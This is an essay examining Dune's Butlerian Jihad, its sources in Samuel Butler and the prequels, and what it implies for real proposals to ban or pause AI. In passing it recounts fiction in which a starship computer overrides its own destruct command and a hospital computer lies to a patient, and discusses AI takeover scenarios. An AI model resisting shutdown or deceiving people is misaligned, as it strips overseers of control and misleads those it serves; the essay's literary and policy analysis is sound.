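# The Butlerian Jihad in Dune as a parable for banning AI

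## What Herbert wrote, what Samuel Butler wrote, and what the prequels added

The Butlerian Jihad is a fictional war in the backstory of *Dune*, Frank Herbert's 1965 science-fiction novel. Humans destroy their computers and robots and establish a religious law against making them again. The war ends some ten thousand years before the novel begins. Herbert never narrates it and his characters seldom mention it, but it explains why their interstellar civilisation has no computers.

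People who want AI development paused or permanently stopped cite the Jihad as a model, while their critics cite it as a warning about what such a movement would become. It is an attractive example because few famous stories show people giving up thinking machines on purpose, and fewer still show them keeping to that decision for millennia. But those who cite it do not all describe the same war. A 2023 essay in RealClearBooks opens with machines trying "to eat us all" and credits Herbert with foreseeing this. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* says people feared the humans who designed and controlled the AI more than the AI itself, and acknowledges that Herbert may simply have wanted computers out of the way so that he could write about power.

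Much of the confusion comes from treating the work of several authors as one account. Herbert wrote very little about the Jihad, and other people later wrote whole prequel novels about it. Long before any of them, the Victorian satirist Samuel Butler had called for the destruction of every machine on earth, and the Jihad may be named after him.

### The 1965 novel

Herbert's fullest statement is an entry in the novel's glossary. He defines the Jihad as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", also calls it the "Great Revolt", and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G. B.G. means "Before Guild", because the calendar of *Dune* counts from the founding of the Spacing Guild, which runs all travel between the stars. The war therefore lasted ninety-three years and ended about a century before the Guild was founded. Its "chief" commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine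 in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert places this commandment in the Orange Catholic Bible, a scripture that a commission of translators compiled from the older religions in the years after the revolt. The word "chief" implies that there were other commandments, but the entry doesn't list them.

In an appendix on the religions of *Dune*, Herbert briefly describes the Jihad as "two generations of chaos", in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and took up a new idea in its place: "Man may not be replaced." Unlike the commandment, which restricts what people may build, this is a claim about their standing.

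The novel's other references to the revolt are brief. Early on, an old woman who has come to test the young hero, Paul Atreides, tells him that people once turned their thinking over to machines, and that this only let "other men with machines" enslave them. Readers have argued over that line ever since. She adds that the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop. Elsewhere, an assassin who serves Paul's enemy, Baron Harkonnen, scornfully tells the Baron that even he could outperform the old computers. In *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, DiTommaso (1992) infers that there had been earlier jihads, because Herbert mentions "The Last Jihad" in a glossary entry on another subject.

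Herbert says little else about the Jihad in the novel. In these passages he names no leader, recounts no battle, and leaves the word "Butlerian" unexplained. DiTommaso regards the Jihad as the most important event in the novel's history, but critics have to infer from stray remarks even which institutions it created. One critic had credited it with producing the Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses. DiTommaso replies that, in Herbert's account, the Landsraad had already been meeting for 2,000 years shortly after the revolt. Herbert's five sequels add little text about the Jihad. The essayist Gwern Branwen's page of *Dune notes* collects fewer than twenty passages on it from across the series, most only a sentence or two long.

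Herbert probably left the Jihad thinly described on purpose. In *Frank Herbert*, a critical study that draws on Herbert's own remarks, O'Reilly (1981) writes that he deliberately left significant pieces of background unfinished so that readers would keep puzzling after the story ended. O'Reilly's examples are the life cycle of the giant sandworms and the history of a secret sisterhood, but the Jihad fits the pattern as well as either.

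People discussing the ban usually mention four groups. Mentats are humans trained to do the work that computers once did. The Spacing Guild holds a monopoly on interstellar transport, and its navigators take a drug, melange, that lets them foresee a safe course. The Bene Gesserit are a secret sisterhood whose members learn extreme control of mind and body and use it to steer politics, religion and noble bloodlines. The Ixians, of the planet Ix, build machines at or beyond the limit of what the commandment allows.

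### Samuel Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

The English writer Samuel Butler lived in New Zealand from 1859 to 1864, largely because of his family, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Butler, Samuel*. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines", which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints in full.

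Butler begins by describing machines as if they had evolved like living things. He compares the lever, the wedge and the pulley to the simplest organisms, and the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, to the higher animals, and he wishes that someone would sort machines into genera and species. He argues that human use does for machines what natural selection does for living things. He finds vestigial organs in a few machines, and compares the shrinking of clocks into watches to the way the largest early vertebrates gave way to smaller and better organised ones. But machines, he says, have advanced by "gigantic strides", while plants and animals developed slowly.

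Butler writes that engineers give machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" each year, and he expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for the human race. He concludes that humans are building their own successors, which will surpass them in power and self-control. He predicts that the machines will keep people as people keep horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated, and that people will probably be better off than in their wild state. Because the machines will need people to breed and repair them, the interests of the two races will be inseparable. Pessimists Archive's description of the machines as "hostile creatures" is hard to reconcile with this text.

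Butler's tone then changes. He writes that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, and that it is only a question of time before the machines hold "the real supremacy over the world". He concludes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", and that people should destroy every machine without exception and go back to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this has become impossible, he argues, the objection only proves that the servitude has already begun.

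If the machines will be kind masters, Butler's call for war depends on the premise that being a well-kept animal is worse than being free but worse off. Butler never states this premise, though Herbert's "Man may not be replaced" comes close to it.

Butler went back to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel whose narrator crosses a mountain range into an unknown country. The people there once had machinery well beyond England's but got rid of it, and the narrator's watch gets him into trouble. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", give the treatise that persuaded them. Its fictional author is less afraid of existing machines than of how fast machines are changing. He also argues that consciousness arose once in a world that had none, so nobody can be sure that it will not arise again in machines. A rival answers that machines are only extra limbs of the human body. He loses the argument,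 and the country destroys every invention of the previous 271 years. Its people settle on that cut-off after years of arguing about whether washerwomen may keep a certain kind of mangle. The quarrel between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" leads to a civil war that halves the population.

So a war over machines, a ban on them and a society that goes on living under the ban were all in print ninety-three years before *Dune*. Butler may not have meant any of it seriously. The letter is full of jokes. He calls the watch a "little creature", says the human race longs to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", and ends by making a gift of the subject to the local Philosophical Society. Two years later he published a second newspaper piece, the one about limbs, which took the opposite side.

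Some reviewers of *Erewhon* read the machine chapters as mockery of Darwin, which Butler denied in the preface to the second edition. He also wrote to Darwin in May 1872 that the idea had started as fun, with no serious meaning, and that the novel used it to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target, he said, was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity.

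Later readers have not felt bound by Butler's own view of his argument. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk when he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Pessimists Archive sets the 1863 letter beside the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks) would probably kill everyone. Readers can reasonably use the argument, since its soundness doesn't depend on what Butler thought of it, but they would be wrong to treat him as an earnest prophet.

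### Is the Jihad named after him?

Most people who raise the question think Herbert named the Jihad after Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. Sci Phi Journal states that the name is an allusion to him, while Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad* says only that it "could very easily be" one. People were making the connection before the prequels gave the war a heroine called Butler. In a mailing-list exchange about *Erewhon*, a correspondent mentioned Herbert's war right after Butler's country, and More (2001) replied simply, "Hence". Branwen, however, denies outright that Herbert named the Jihad after Butler.

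*Rage against the machine* (2014), a post on a personal blog, instead traces the name to Frank Butler, a lawyer from Stanwood, Washington, who as a student had helped to stop a freeway being built through Seattle. According to the post, Herbert was a friend who borrowed the name in tribute to the campaign. The dates make this unlikely. Crosscut's *Concrete dragons* (2013), which tells the story of the freeway from Butler's own recollections, puts him and Herbert together at a weekend training for activists in the spring of 1970. Herbert, then a reporter for a Seattle paper, was trying to get every student he met to buy *Dune*, which had been out for five years. Butler was 65 in 2013, so he was about seventeen when the novel appeared, and the campaign had not yet happened. Unless the two had met much earlier, Herbert could not have taken the name from him.

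The evidence that Herbert drew on Samuel Butler is circumstantial but stronger. Butler's anti-machine war closely resembles Herbert's, and Herbert liked to hide references in names. O'Reilly reports that he chose each name with care, sometimes for an association and sometimes for his own amusement "or that of the occasional scholar", and that he took the hero's surname, Atreides, from the family of Agamemnon. Herbert also gave his characters sentences from Kierkegaard and others without acknowledgment, so his silence about Samuel Butler is only weak evidence against the influence.

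The critics who studied Herbert most closely do not mention a link to Samuel Butler either. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* suggests instead that the Jihad originated in the fear of computers in Herbert's own day, and cites an article Herbert wrote for the *San Francisco Examiner* in 1968. In it, Herbert imagined the history books of 2068 describing a bloody revolt at the turn of the century, after computer files had been used to harass people whose views differed from the majority's. O'Reilly concedes that the article came some years after *Dune*. Touponce's *Frank Herbert* (1988), a study based on Herbert's manuscripts and taped interviews, has no index entry for Butler. Neither critic was asking where the name came from, though, so these omissions are only weak evidence against the link.

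If Herbert ever answered the question, the answer is most likely in his archive at California State University, Fullerton. Touponce cites a tape there on which Herbert and his friend Willis McNelly, a professor at the university, discuss the background meanings of the people and places in the series. The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Fullerton Archival Audio* lists transcripts of recordings from 1980 that include McNelly discussing the *Dune* universe. For now the allusion is a good guess, as none of the writers who assert or reject it cites any statement by Herbert on the subject.

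### The encyclopedia, the abandoned prequel and Omnius

McNelly was also the first to fill the gap Herbert left. In 1984 he published *The Dune Encyclopedia*, a collection of articles by many contributors, written as if scholars inside the fictional world had compiled it. In it, the Jihad has a founder, Jehanne Butler. A hospital directed by a self-programming computer aborts her unborn child and tells her that the abortion was medically necessary. She discovers that it was not, and that the computer has been ending other pregnancies on the same pretext. This discovery starts the revolt. Jehanne comes from the encyclopedia, although Dune Wiki attributes her to Herbert's own backstory.

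The book's authority is a matter of taste. Herbert approved of it in his foreword but did not reveal what he would do in later novels. Touponce calls it the "single greatest source of information" about Herbert's world, though McNelly read parts of Touponce's study in draft and supplied him with material. DiTommaso enjoyed it but set it aside as "more a fan's guide to the series than an effective research tool".

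In a recollection that Branwen reproduces in *Dune notes*, McNelly says he proposed that he and Herbert co-write a novel about the Jihad, and that Herbert agreed to his general outline. By McNelly's account, the novel would have broadly followed the encyclopedia's version, and a first chapter existed when Herbert's death in 1986 ended the project. McNelly was recalling conversations held largely by telephone, and he acknowledges that he has no written notes from Herbert about the novel. If he remembered correctly, Herbert was content near the end of his life with a Jihad that began with a computer in a hospital.

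Most people now first meet a different version of the war, told by Herbert's son Brian and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson in the Legends of Dune trilogy: *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *The Machine Crusade* (2003) and *The Battle of Corrin* (2004). In these prequels, humanity has grown complacent and dependent on its machines, and twenty ambitious humans exploit that dependence to seize power. They call themselves Titans and prolong their lives by becoming "cymeks", with their brains moved into canisters that plug into mechanical bodies. Then they lose control of an artificial intelligence they designed. It becomes Omnius, a single mind distributed across many planets, and enslaves the people on them. A League of Nobles holds out on the remaining free worlds.

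A murder turns the war over machine rule into a holy war. The machines capture Serena Butler, the daughter of a League politician, and place her in the household of Erasmus, a robot that studies human beings by vivisecting them. She gives birth to a son, and Erasmus, who finds the child a distraction, kills him in front of her. The slaves of Earth revolt, the child becomes the first martyr, and Serena becomes the movement's priestess, with a slave overseer, Iblis Ginjo, as its politician and organiser. The humans win their first victory by destroying Earth with nuclear weapons, because Omnius is there. Decades later, when her own side is tired of fighting, Serena provokes the machines into killing her so that the war will go on. By 108 B.G., the year the Jihad ends according to Herbert's glossary, her great-grandniece is leading a cult in her name that hates all technology.

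Powell's carries the prologue to the first prequel novel, which introduces a story of "free humans rebelling against the domination of robots, computers, and cymeks". Herbert's glossary mentions computers and robots but not their domination of humans. The prequels and the encyclopedia both include a woman named Butler who loses a child to a machine, a detail also missing from Herbert's glossary and appendix.

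Whether Frank Herbert had any of this in mind is disputed. According to the publisher's summary of *The Butlerian Jihad* on the official Dune Novels site, Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson were "working from Frank Herbert's own notes". In an interview that Branwen quotes, Brian Herbert said he found notes for a seventh *Dune* novel in safe-deposit boxes, and Anderson said that more boxes of notes went into an earlier trilogy about the noble houses. Neither mentions a plan for the Jihad in that exchange. Branwen thinks the notes "are probably overstated". They may contain more than their critics suppose, but none of these statements attributes Omnius to Frank Herbert.

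Anyone who cites the Jihad as humanity overthrowing a machine that had already conquered it is citing the prequels, since no earlier version has such a machine.

| Version | Who rules before the revolt | Who rebels | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* (1872) | Humans | The anti-machinists | They expect machines to overtake humanity |
| Frank Herbert, *Dune* (1965) | People with machines, over people who had handed them their thinking | The masses, under no named leader | "Man may not be replaced" |
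| *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984) | Humans who leave life-and-death decisions to computers | Jehanne Butler and her followers | A hospital's computer ends her pregnancy and lies about the reason |
| Legends of Dune (2002–2004) | Omnius, over enslaved humans | Slaves and free humans, with Serena Butler as priestess | Machine rule, and a robot's murder of her son |

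## What the Jihad was fought against

Readers disagree about what the rebels in the Butlerian Jihad were trying to end, and most of their answers fall under one of three accounts. On the domination account, the people who owned the machines used them to enslave everyone else. On the surrender account, people had stopped thinking and choosing for themselves, which would have been a loss even if nobody had taken advantage of it. On the takeover account, the machines escaped human control and enslaved or killed people. The prequels tell a takeover story, with Omnius as the conqueror, but Herbert's own six novels are much harder to read that way.

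### Domination and surrender

The domination account rests mainly on a remark in *Dune* that Gaius Helen Mohiam, a Reverend Mother (a senior member) of the Bene Gesserit, makes to Paul Atreides. She says that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but were enslaved by "other men with machines". Popular Science expands her remark into a description of a society in which overreliance on machines had produced a ruling class of technocrats.

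McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, also thinks the story is about domination. He argues against people who use the commandment as an anti-AI slogan, and calls the Jihad "a war on technocracy, not technology". But he points out that Mohiam is not a neutral historian. Her order is near the top of a feudal empire and benefits from it, and she is putting Paul through a deadly test when she makes the remark. This is a problem for McBryde's reading, because her remark is his best evidence for it.

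The sequels add little. In one, Herbert describes a fencing machine, about the nearest thing to a robot in the novels, and writes that the Jihad had not ended the "aura of aristocratic vice" around such devices. This at least suggests that the rich had once owned them. But in the same passage he writes that people had been "guided by an artificial intelligence" and mentions no owners.

Herbert gave the surrender account much more support. In *Children of Dune*, Paul's son Leto II, who carries the memories of his ancestors, relives the crusade through one of them. He hears a preacher tell a congregation that "Humans must set their own guidelines" and that machines cannot do this for them. The preacher wants to get rid of "the things which destroy us as humans". In *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto, by then a tyrant who has ruled for thousands of years, says that "The target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude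 as much as the machines". He says humans had set the machines to usurp their sense of beauty and the selfhood "out of which we make living judgments". He adds that the real danger of such machines is that they increase the number of things people can do without thinking.

Herbert never defines the "machine-attitude", but he sketches a man who seems to have it. The man's gods are "Routine and Records", and he relies on Mentats and enormous filing systems. He dutifully repeats that nobody may make a machine in the image of the mind, but he prefers "statistics to individuals". He can obey the commandment literally and still think in the way the crusaders hated.

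Some of the Jihad's lessons have nothing to do with computers. In *Dune Messiah*, a Reverend Mother recoils from a proposal to conceive a child artificially, because the Jihad taught that nobody may treat people as breeding animals. Her objection is inconsistent, since her own order has been breeding people for generations. Branwen notes in *Dune notes* that she is offended by the insult to human aspirations and is not thinking of killer machines.

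These passages are hard to reconcile with McBryde's claim that the tools were never the target, since Leto names the machines alongside the attitude. But surrender alone doesn't fully explain the Jihad either. If people had adopted the machines freely and could have switched them off, it is hard to see whom they fought for ninety-three years. On the domination account, they fought the people who stood to lose their power. Mohiam's remark joins the two accounts, with men first giving up their thinking and other men then enslaving them. That sequence is probably the best short statement of what Herbert had in mind.

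### Did the machines take over?

Plough's *Maniacal Visions* describes a war against thinking machines that "endeavored to replace humanity". Reason's *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity* says more cautiously that people destroyed the computers "because they felt the machines controlled them".

Branwen rejects the takeover account in *Dune notes*. Mohiam says that men turned their thinking over to machines, so nobody forced them. The preacher complains about who sets the guidelines, which Branwen argues would be an odd way to rally the survivors of a zombie attack. If the trouble had been murderous machines, a ban on autonomous ones would have been enough, and "Man may not be replaced" would have been a strange lesson to draw. Herbert also writes that the Ixians made devices "in the image of the mind", the very thing that had set off the Jihad. Branwen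 infers that people abhorred the machines for what they were, regardless of what they had done.

The argument about the preacher is weaker than it looks, since wartime speakers often talk about freedom and dignity even while an enemy is killing their people. The point about the Ixians is stronger because Herbert comes close to stating a cause for the Jihad there.

Branwen's most elaborate argument concerns Alia, Paul's sister, who also has her ancestors' memories. In *Children of Dune* she no longer trusts her Mentat, Duncan Idaho, and longs for "a compliant machine", because "You could never distrust a machine." Branwen argues that a machine that could advise a ruler as well as a Mentat would be a powerful AI. If a powerful AI had once enslaved humanity and tried to destroy it, Alia would remember, and she could not believe that a machine like this would be compliant. Because she does believe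 it, Branwen concludes that the Jihad was not a war against such an AI.

This works fairly well against Omnius but less well against milder losses of control. Someone who knows that some machines disobeyed may still want one that obeys, and might well say "compliant" for that reason. Alia is also an unreliable witness, since in that novel a dead ancestor's personality is taking over her mind. Other characters don't share her trust either. Herbert writes in *Dune Messiah* that computers had "inspired distrust" ever since the Jihad.

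The best evidence that the machines were more than their owners' tools is the phrase "conscious robots" in the glossary of *Dune*. Herbert had no need to make any of them conscious if they were only tools, and a conscious robot might well have purposes of its own. However, he doesn't describe these robots doing anything, so the phrase shows only that the crusaders destroyed them or wanted to.

*God Emperor of Dune* includes a vision of machines hunting people, but it shows a possible future more than ten thousand years after the Jihad, so it doesn't explain why the Jihad began. In the vision, a young woman named Siona sees humans cowering in burrows while "seeking machines" come nearer. Leto also recalls that the Ixians considered building a self-improving weapon that would look for living things and destroy them. Branwen accepts that machines would have exterminated humanity in the future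 Siona sees if Leto had not prevented it.

In *Destination: Void* (1966), which Herbert published a year after *Dune*, the crew of a starship try to make its computer conscious. A program would need an instruction for every possible danger, and nobody can foresee them all, so the ship needs something that can judge. The crew call this the problem of infinite design. As O'Reilly recounts, the chaplain decides that what they have made is too dangerous and presses a hidden destruct button. The command wakes the computer, which overrides it and turns out to be a kind of god. This story is much closer to modern fears about AI than anything Herbert wrote about the Jihad, but it is set in a different fictional world, and the crew build the dangerous mind on purpose because they need its judgment.

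### What Herbert said about real computers

In 1980 Herbert published *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers. His co-author was Max Barnard, a computer professional who, according to Apple II Bits' piece of the same title, had designed Herbert's home system. To make the subject less forbidding, they wrote "information" instead of "input" and "storage" instead of "memory".

In the passages of the book that Branwen reproduces, Herbert and Barnard blame talk of "computer intelligence" for holding back the useful spread of personal computers. They describe the "scare story" in which computer intelligence one day defeats human intelligence, and reply that it "makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen". They also dislike the phrase "electronic brains". According to Ansible's *The Home Computer Handbook*, a scathing review of the British edition, their reasons are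 that computers are not intelligent, that they do only what people tell them, and that every supposed computer error leads back to a human being. The review objects that cosmic rays can flip a bit in a computer's memory with no human at fault. The claim that computers do only what people tell them fits today's AI models even less well, because they learn most of their behaviour from data rather than from written instructions.

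Herbert and Barnard find fault with how people use their tools and with "the beliefs we invest in them". They also question "the power structures that have grown up around such systems", and Ansible complains that they accuse elitists of pretending computers are complicated to hide things. These views are close to the domination and surrender accounts. But according to Ansible, Herbert and Barnard also call symbiosis with home computers humanity's next evolutionary leap, so Herbert was hardly recommending a Jihad to his readers.

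The book is a limited guide to *Dune*. It came out fifteen years later, it has a second author, and people urging the public to buy computers have a reason to play down the dangers. Herbert may also have meant the words about science-fiction drama literally. *God Emperor of Dune*, with its seeking machines, appeared the next year.

### The pocket calculator

Sci Phi Journal remarks that the people of *Dune* lack even pocket calculators. This is hard to explain on any of the three accounts. A calculator cannot seize power, owning one gives a person little power over others, and even on the surrender account, leaving long division to a machine seems a small loss.

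In an essay called "Leto among the Machines", Virgil Kurkjian tries to explain the ban's reach with Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One of his examples is hiring. Suppose that a hundred people apply to be programmers and twenty of them are good. The employer sets a short coding problem, which eighteen of the good programmers solve and only eight of the others, so about 69 per cent of those who pass are good. The employer then uses the same problem year after year, and applicants begin to look up the answer. Now nineteen good programmers pass, along with sixty-four of the others, and the share falls to 23 per cent. Picking names out of a hat would give 20 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

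A human interviewer who notices this can ask a different question, but a machine that only compares a score with a pass mark will keep making the same comparison. Kurkjian concludes that simple machines are in one respect worse than clever ones, because they need cruder signals, which people can fake more easily. He would therefore extend the worry even to a device that can only compare two numbers. He takes Leto's "machine-attitude" to mean the habit of deciding by such comparisons, with or without a machine.

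Adamas Nemesis' *Nemesis Among the Machines* replies that most people would call this bureaucracy. The fault lies in officials who will not use their own judgment, and it would remain if every computer were destroyed. Adamas Nemesis then attributes the officials' behaviour to sadism on very thin evidence, but the narrower objection about bureaucracy is a good one. The proposed remedies are to make an identifiable person answerable for each decision, to let people overrule the machines, and to vary the pass mark at random so that nobody can aim at it. A machine can vary the pass mark as well as a person can, which weakens the case against machines in particular.

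Kurkjian grants that a single-minded official who applies the same rule does the same harm, and says that machines apply such rules faster and make them harder to ignore. That is a fair answer about automated hiring, but it doesn't apply to calculators, because nobody can game multiplication. The harm begins when someone uses the result to decide who gets a job, and that person could have worked it out on paper. Goodhart's law supports restricting scoring systems and leaving arithmetic alone.

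Branwen has a different answer, which starts from Mohiam's comment that the revolt "took away a crutch". On this reading, Herbert's deepest fear was stagnation. The universe keeps changing, and people who let machines think for them will not develop the abilities they need to meet unforeseen dangers. Branwen writes that machines that replace thinking therefore threaten human survival, "but not because of shooting laser eyes". A forklift is harmless because no one could lift two tons by hand anyway, but a computer that plans the economy or pilots the ship takes over work that might have helped people grow.

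The crutch reading accounts for the calculator better than Kurkjian's does. People who always carry a calculator have little reason to train their arithmetic, and Herbert's society produces Mentats by training such mental skills as far as they will go. Still, Mohiam is describing what the revolt achieved, which may not be why anyone joined it. The argument also applies to writing, which relieves people of the need to remember, yet the people of *Dune* keep books and filing systems.

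### What each account implies for AI

The domination account is the relevant one for people who worry about concentrated power. Feldman (2024), in *The Voice*, draws on *Dune* to argue that the urgent threat is "not AI running rampant, but AI tightly controlled with malevolent intent". His model is the Bene Gesserit, who can influence people by subtly controlling their own voices. He fears that generative AI will let governments and companies do something similar to millions of people, one at a time. But his remedy is more AI, in the form of software that warns users when someone is trying to manipulate them and then leaves the choice to them. He tried the idea on the phishing email that hackers used against the Democratic Party's John Podesta, and GPT-4 rated it "almost certainly malicious" based on its false urgency, its suspicious link and the sender's location. On this view, a ban could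 do harm if it took such tools away from the public but exempted governments.

The surrender account matches the worry about dependence on AI. Popular Science refers to growing evidence that heavy use of AI affects people's cognitive abilities. The Blaze's *What Dune teaches us about human achievement and the dangers of AI* recommends refraining from technology that makes life easier "at the cost of your competence", and warns that nobody will become a great artist by typing prompts. This restraint concerns how people use AI at school, at work and at home. Stopping the development of more capable models would do little for someone who already leaves most of their writing to a chatbot, and personal restraint would not stop a laboratory from building a superintelligence.

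The takeover account of the Jihad matches the worry about losing control of AI, and Reason makes the connection by using the Jihad to introduce *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If an AI might escape its makers' control, it matters much less who the makers are or how sensibly the public uses chatbots. The remedy is to ban building systems that nobody knows how to control, or to pause building them until someone does. Such a rule could still allow calculators and most existing software. People who invoke the Jihad against superintelligence usually want this remedy, although the takeover account has the least support in Herbert's novels.

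## The commandment as a rule for real AI

A law against AI has to specify which machines it covers and how an inspector would recognise one, details that a commandment in a novel can leave vague. In his June 2021 essay "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI", the neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to turn Herbert's rule into something a government could apply. The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied in *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”* (2021). Their exchange covers most of the arguments people have since made for and against such a ban.

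### Hoel's case, premise by premise

Hoel's first premise is that strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, is wrong in itself. He avoids arguing from forecasts because it is as easy to imagine wonderful hospitals and endless leisure as robots hunting people. He calls strong AI an abomination, a mind that did not evolve as ours did, and asks what anyone would do with it except keep it as a slave. He therefore proposes treating research on it like research on human-animal hybrids. In another essay, *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, Hoel writes that the most neglected long-term goal is "making sure that humanity remains human", which is close to Herbert's "Man may not be replaced."

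De Vries accepts that people shouldn't create abominations but thinks the benefits outweigh the wrong. On this view, creating a few unhappy early minds might be justified by the millions of human lives that AI could save or improve, and by the many healthy AIs that would come later. The appeal to future AIs is weak, because if possible beings had a claim to exist, people would also have a duty to have as many children as they could. A better objection is that a machine may be intelligent without being conscious. The worry about slaves applies only to machines that can feel, but an unfeeling machine could still be dangerous. When a reader raised this, Hoel answered that intelligence alone also creates moral problems, but he then needs a further argument against building unfeeling machines, and it will probably be about consequences.

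The second premise is that regulators can tell forbidden systems from permitted ones. Hoel would put the burden of proof on a system's developers, who "should have to show that it can't do certain things", that it fails general tests, that it is specialised in some fundamental way, and that it is "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are".

De Vries replies that the only way to learn whether a system passes a test is to build it and run the test. If it passes, somebody has to decide whether to "euthanise" it. This is a bigger problem for Hoel than for a regulator who worries about accidents, who can test a system in isolation before release, as with a new drug. If making the system is wrong in itself, the developer has already done wrong by the time the results come in. De Vries adds that the forbidden abilities may be hard to separate from the ones the developer wants.

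He also objects, rightly, that nobody can measure consciousness. Hoel himself says that science lacks a theory of it. Without one, a developer could not prove that even a thermostat isn't conscious, so regulators would have to ban everything or ignore the clause. De Vries also contrasts Hoel with the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who proposed giving AI systems the ability to report their own internal states so that people could hold them to account. De Vries counts that ability among the main functions of consciousness, so accountable AI might have to be conscious. But a program can report on its own workings without feeling anything, and engineers can also inspect it from outside. The demand for generality tests is easier to defend than the demand about consciousness, since examiners can at least observe how many different tasks a system performs.

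Hoel's argument is a moral one, but it also needs a third premise, that people can bear to give up the benefits. De Vries's main example of a benefit is self-driving cars. Road accidents killed about 1.35 million people in 2016, and he estimates that preventing a tenth of those deaths would save 135,000 lives a year. The figure is a reasonable guess, but it is an argument against a ban that Hoel did not propose, because driving software is specialised and Hoel told a reader that there is no stopping weak AI. De Vries would need a benefit that only a general system could provide. Another reader of Hoel's essay argued that the benefits would still be there after a pause of a few centuries. That is true for humanity as a whole, but people who are ill now would miss them.

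Finally, the ban has to hold everywhere. De Vries thinks some states, such as North Korea, would never sign a treaty, and he would rather see "more enlightened civilisations" build strong AI first. Hoel was hopeful because only big technology companies have the computing power and expertise to train the largest models, and governments know how to regulate big companies. That helps a willing government enforce the ban at home, but it does little to stop a government that wants to break it. A commenter on his essay cites the treaty against biological weapons as a success, but the Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, so the precedent supports both sides.

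De Vries's alternative was to involve ethics institutes in developing strong AI. One institute he listed, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

### A taboo on all computing

Hoel's rule is narrow, and much of the trouble with it is deciding where to draw the line. Herbert's characters avoid that trouble by shunning nearly all computers. A reader commenting on Kurkjian's essay about Goodhart's law argued that this is more practical. If you wanted nobody to build strong AI for the next ten thousand years, you could tell people that strong AI is terrible but anything short of it is fine, or you could instil a deep hatred of all computing and let them invent the justifications afterwards. The reader thought the second would work much better, because people are bad at solving coordination problems without absolute rules. Kurkjian replied that he would normally draw the same lesson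 from the Jihad.

The reader describes a taboo, a prohibition that people keep because they find the act abhorrent, without weighing the pros and cons each time. This one has two advantages over a fine-grained rule. Nobody has to test a machine, because any computer is a violation. Permitted work also cannot supply the parts for forbidden work, whereas under Hoel's rule engineers could keep improving chips, training methods and driving software until the last step to a general system was small and tempting.

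A taboo on computing forbids harmless machines along with dangerous ones. It would take away hospital scanners, weather forecasts and the self-driving cars, so de Vries's objection about lost lives applies to this proposal, though not to Hoel's. Such a broad rule may also be harder to keep than a ban on superintelligence, which would require only a handful of companies to forgo something they hope to build. Under a ban on computing, everyone would have to give up something they use all day, and anyone who cheated would gain a huge advantage.

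A taboo is also poorly suited to a pause, which is meant to end when stated conditions are met. People who have learned to hate computers are unlikely to stop hating them when a committee announces that the safety problems have been solved. The argument is strongest for someone who wants a ban with no planned end and thinks it is worth losing almost any amount of computing.

### What people mean by a new Butlerian Jihad

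Few of the people who now call for a Butlerian Jihad want either Hoel's licensing test or the abolition of computers. Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, suggests that it may be time to "shun" generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Individuals can do this today, without inspectors. The machines feared in science fiction, he writes, are both "strong" (conscious) and general (proficient wherever the human mind is), but the ones causing the trouble are weak and narrow, meaning that they are not conscious and do one task well. His categories have dated, though. He classes a chatbot as narrow AI, along with a chess engine, but the chatbots of 2026 write software and prove theorems, and would fail Hoel's requirement of specialisation.

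Others want a ban to protect people's jobs. Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I*, published in the spring after ChatGPT's release, starts from an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium and asks for an indefinite ban instead. National codes would set what each industry may automate and would be politically hard to loosen. The basic rule would be that AI is less permissible the more "generalized, generative, open-ended, and human-like" it is. Existing data analysis could continue, as could specialised AI in laboratories and factories. The essayist hopes that office and manual workers will unite behind this, since neither group can know whose jobs will go next, but concedes that the country would probably be less productive.

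Compact's essayist also exempts military AI as far as the United States needs it to keep up with its rivals. This exemption could undo the ban. The scheme explicitly aims to prevent artificial general intelligence, but if a rival builds a general system for its armed forces, the exemption would let the United States build one too. The essayist expects Washington and Beijing to restrict themselves to limited systems because both would fear a malfunction, so the domestic ban depends on an arms-control agreement.

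Two posts on the forum LessWrong, "In Defense of a Butlerian Jihad" and "It is (probably) time for a Butlerian Jihad", use the phrase to mean a halt to advanced AI. One commenter there uses it to mean a revolt that they expect AI to cause. The commenter argues that AI will take over work done on screens well before robots can do much physical work, so millions of people will lose their jobs before they see any benefit. On this view, the way to avoid a Jihad is to slow AI down.

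The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft links to a wiki page about the Jihad in a slide headed *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA and then resumed experiments they had voluntarily suspended. That makes Asilomar a model for a temporary pause, which is odd to pair with a war that ended in a permanent ban. The link may be partly a joke, since the slide goes on to suggest that "perhaps we need some HCAI research", meaning human-centred AI.

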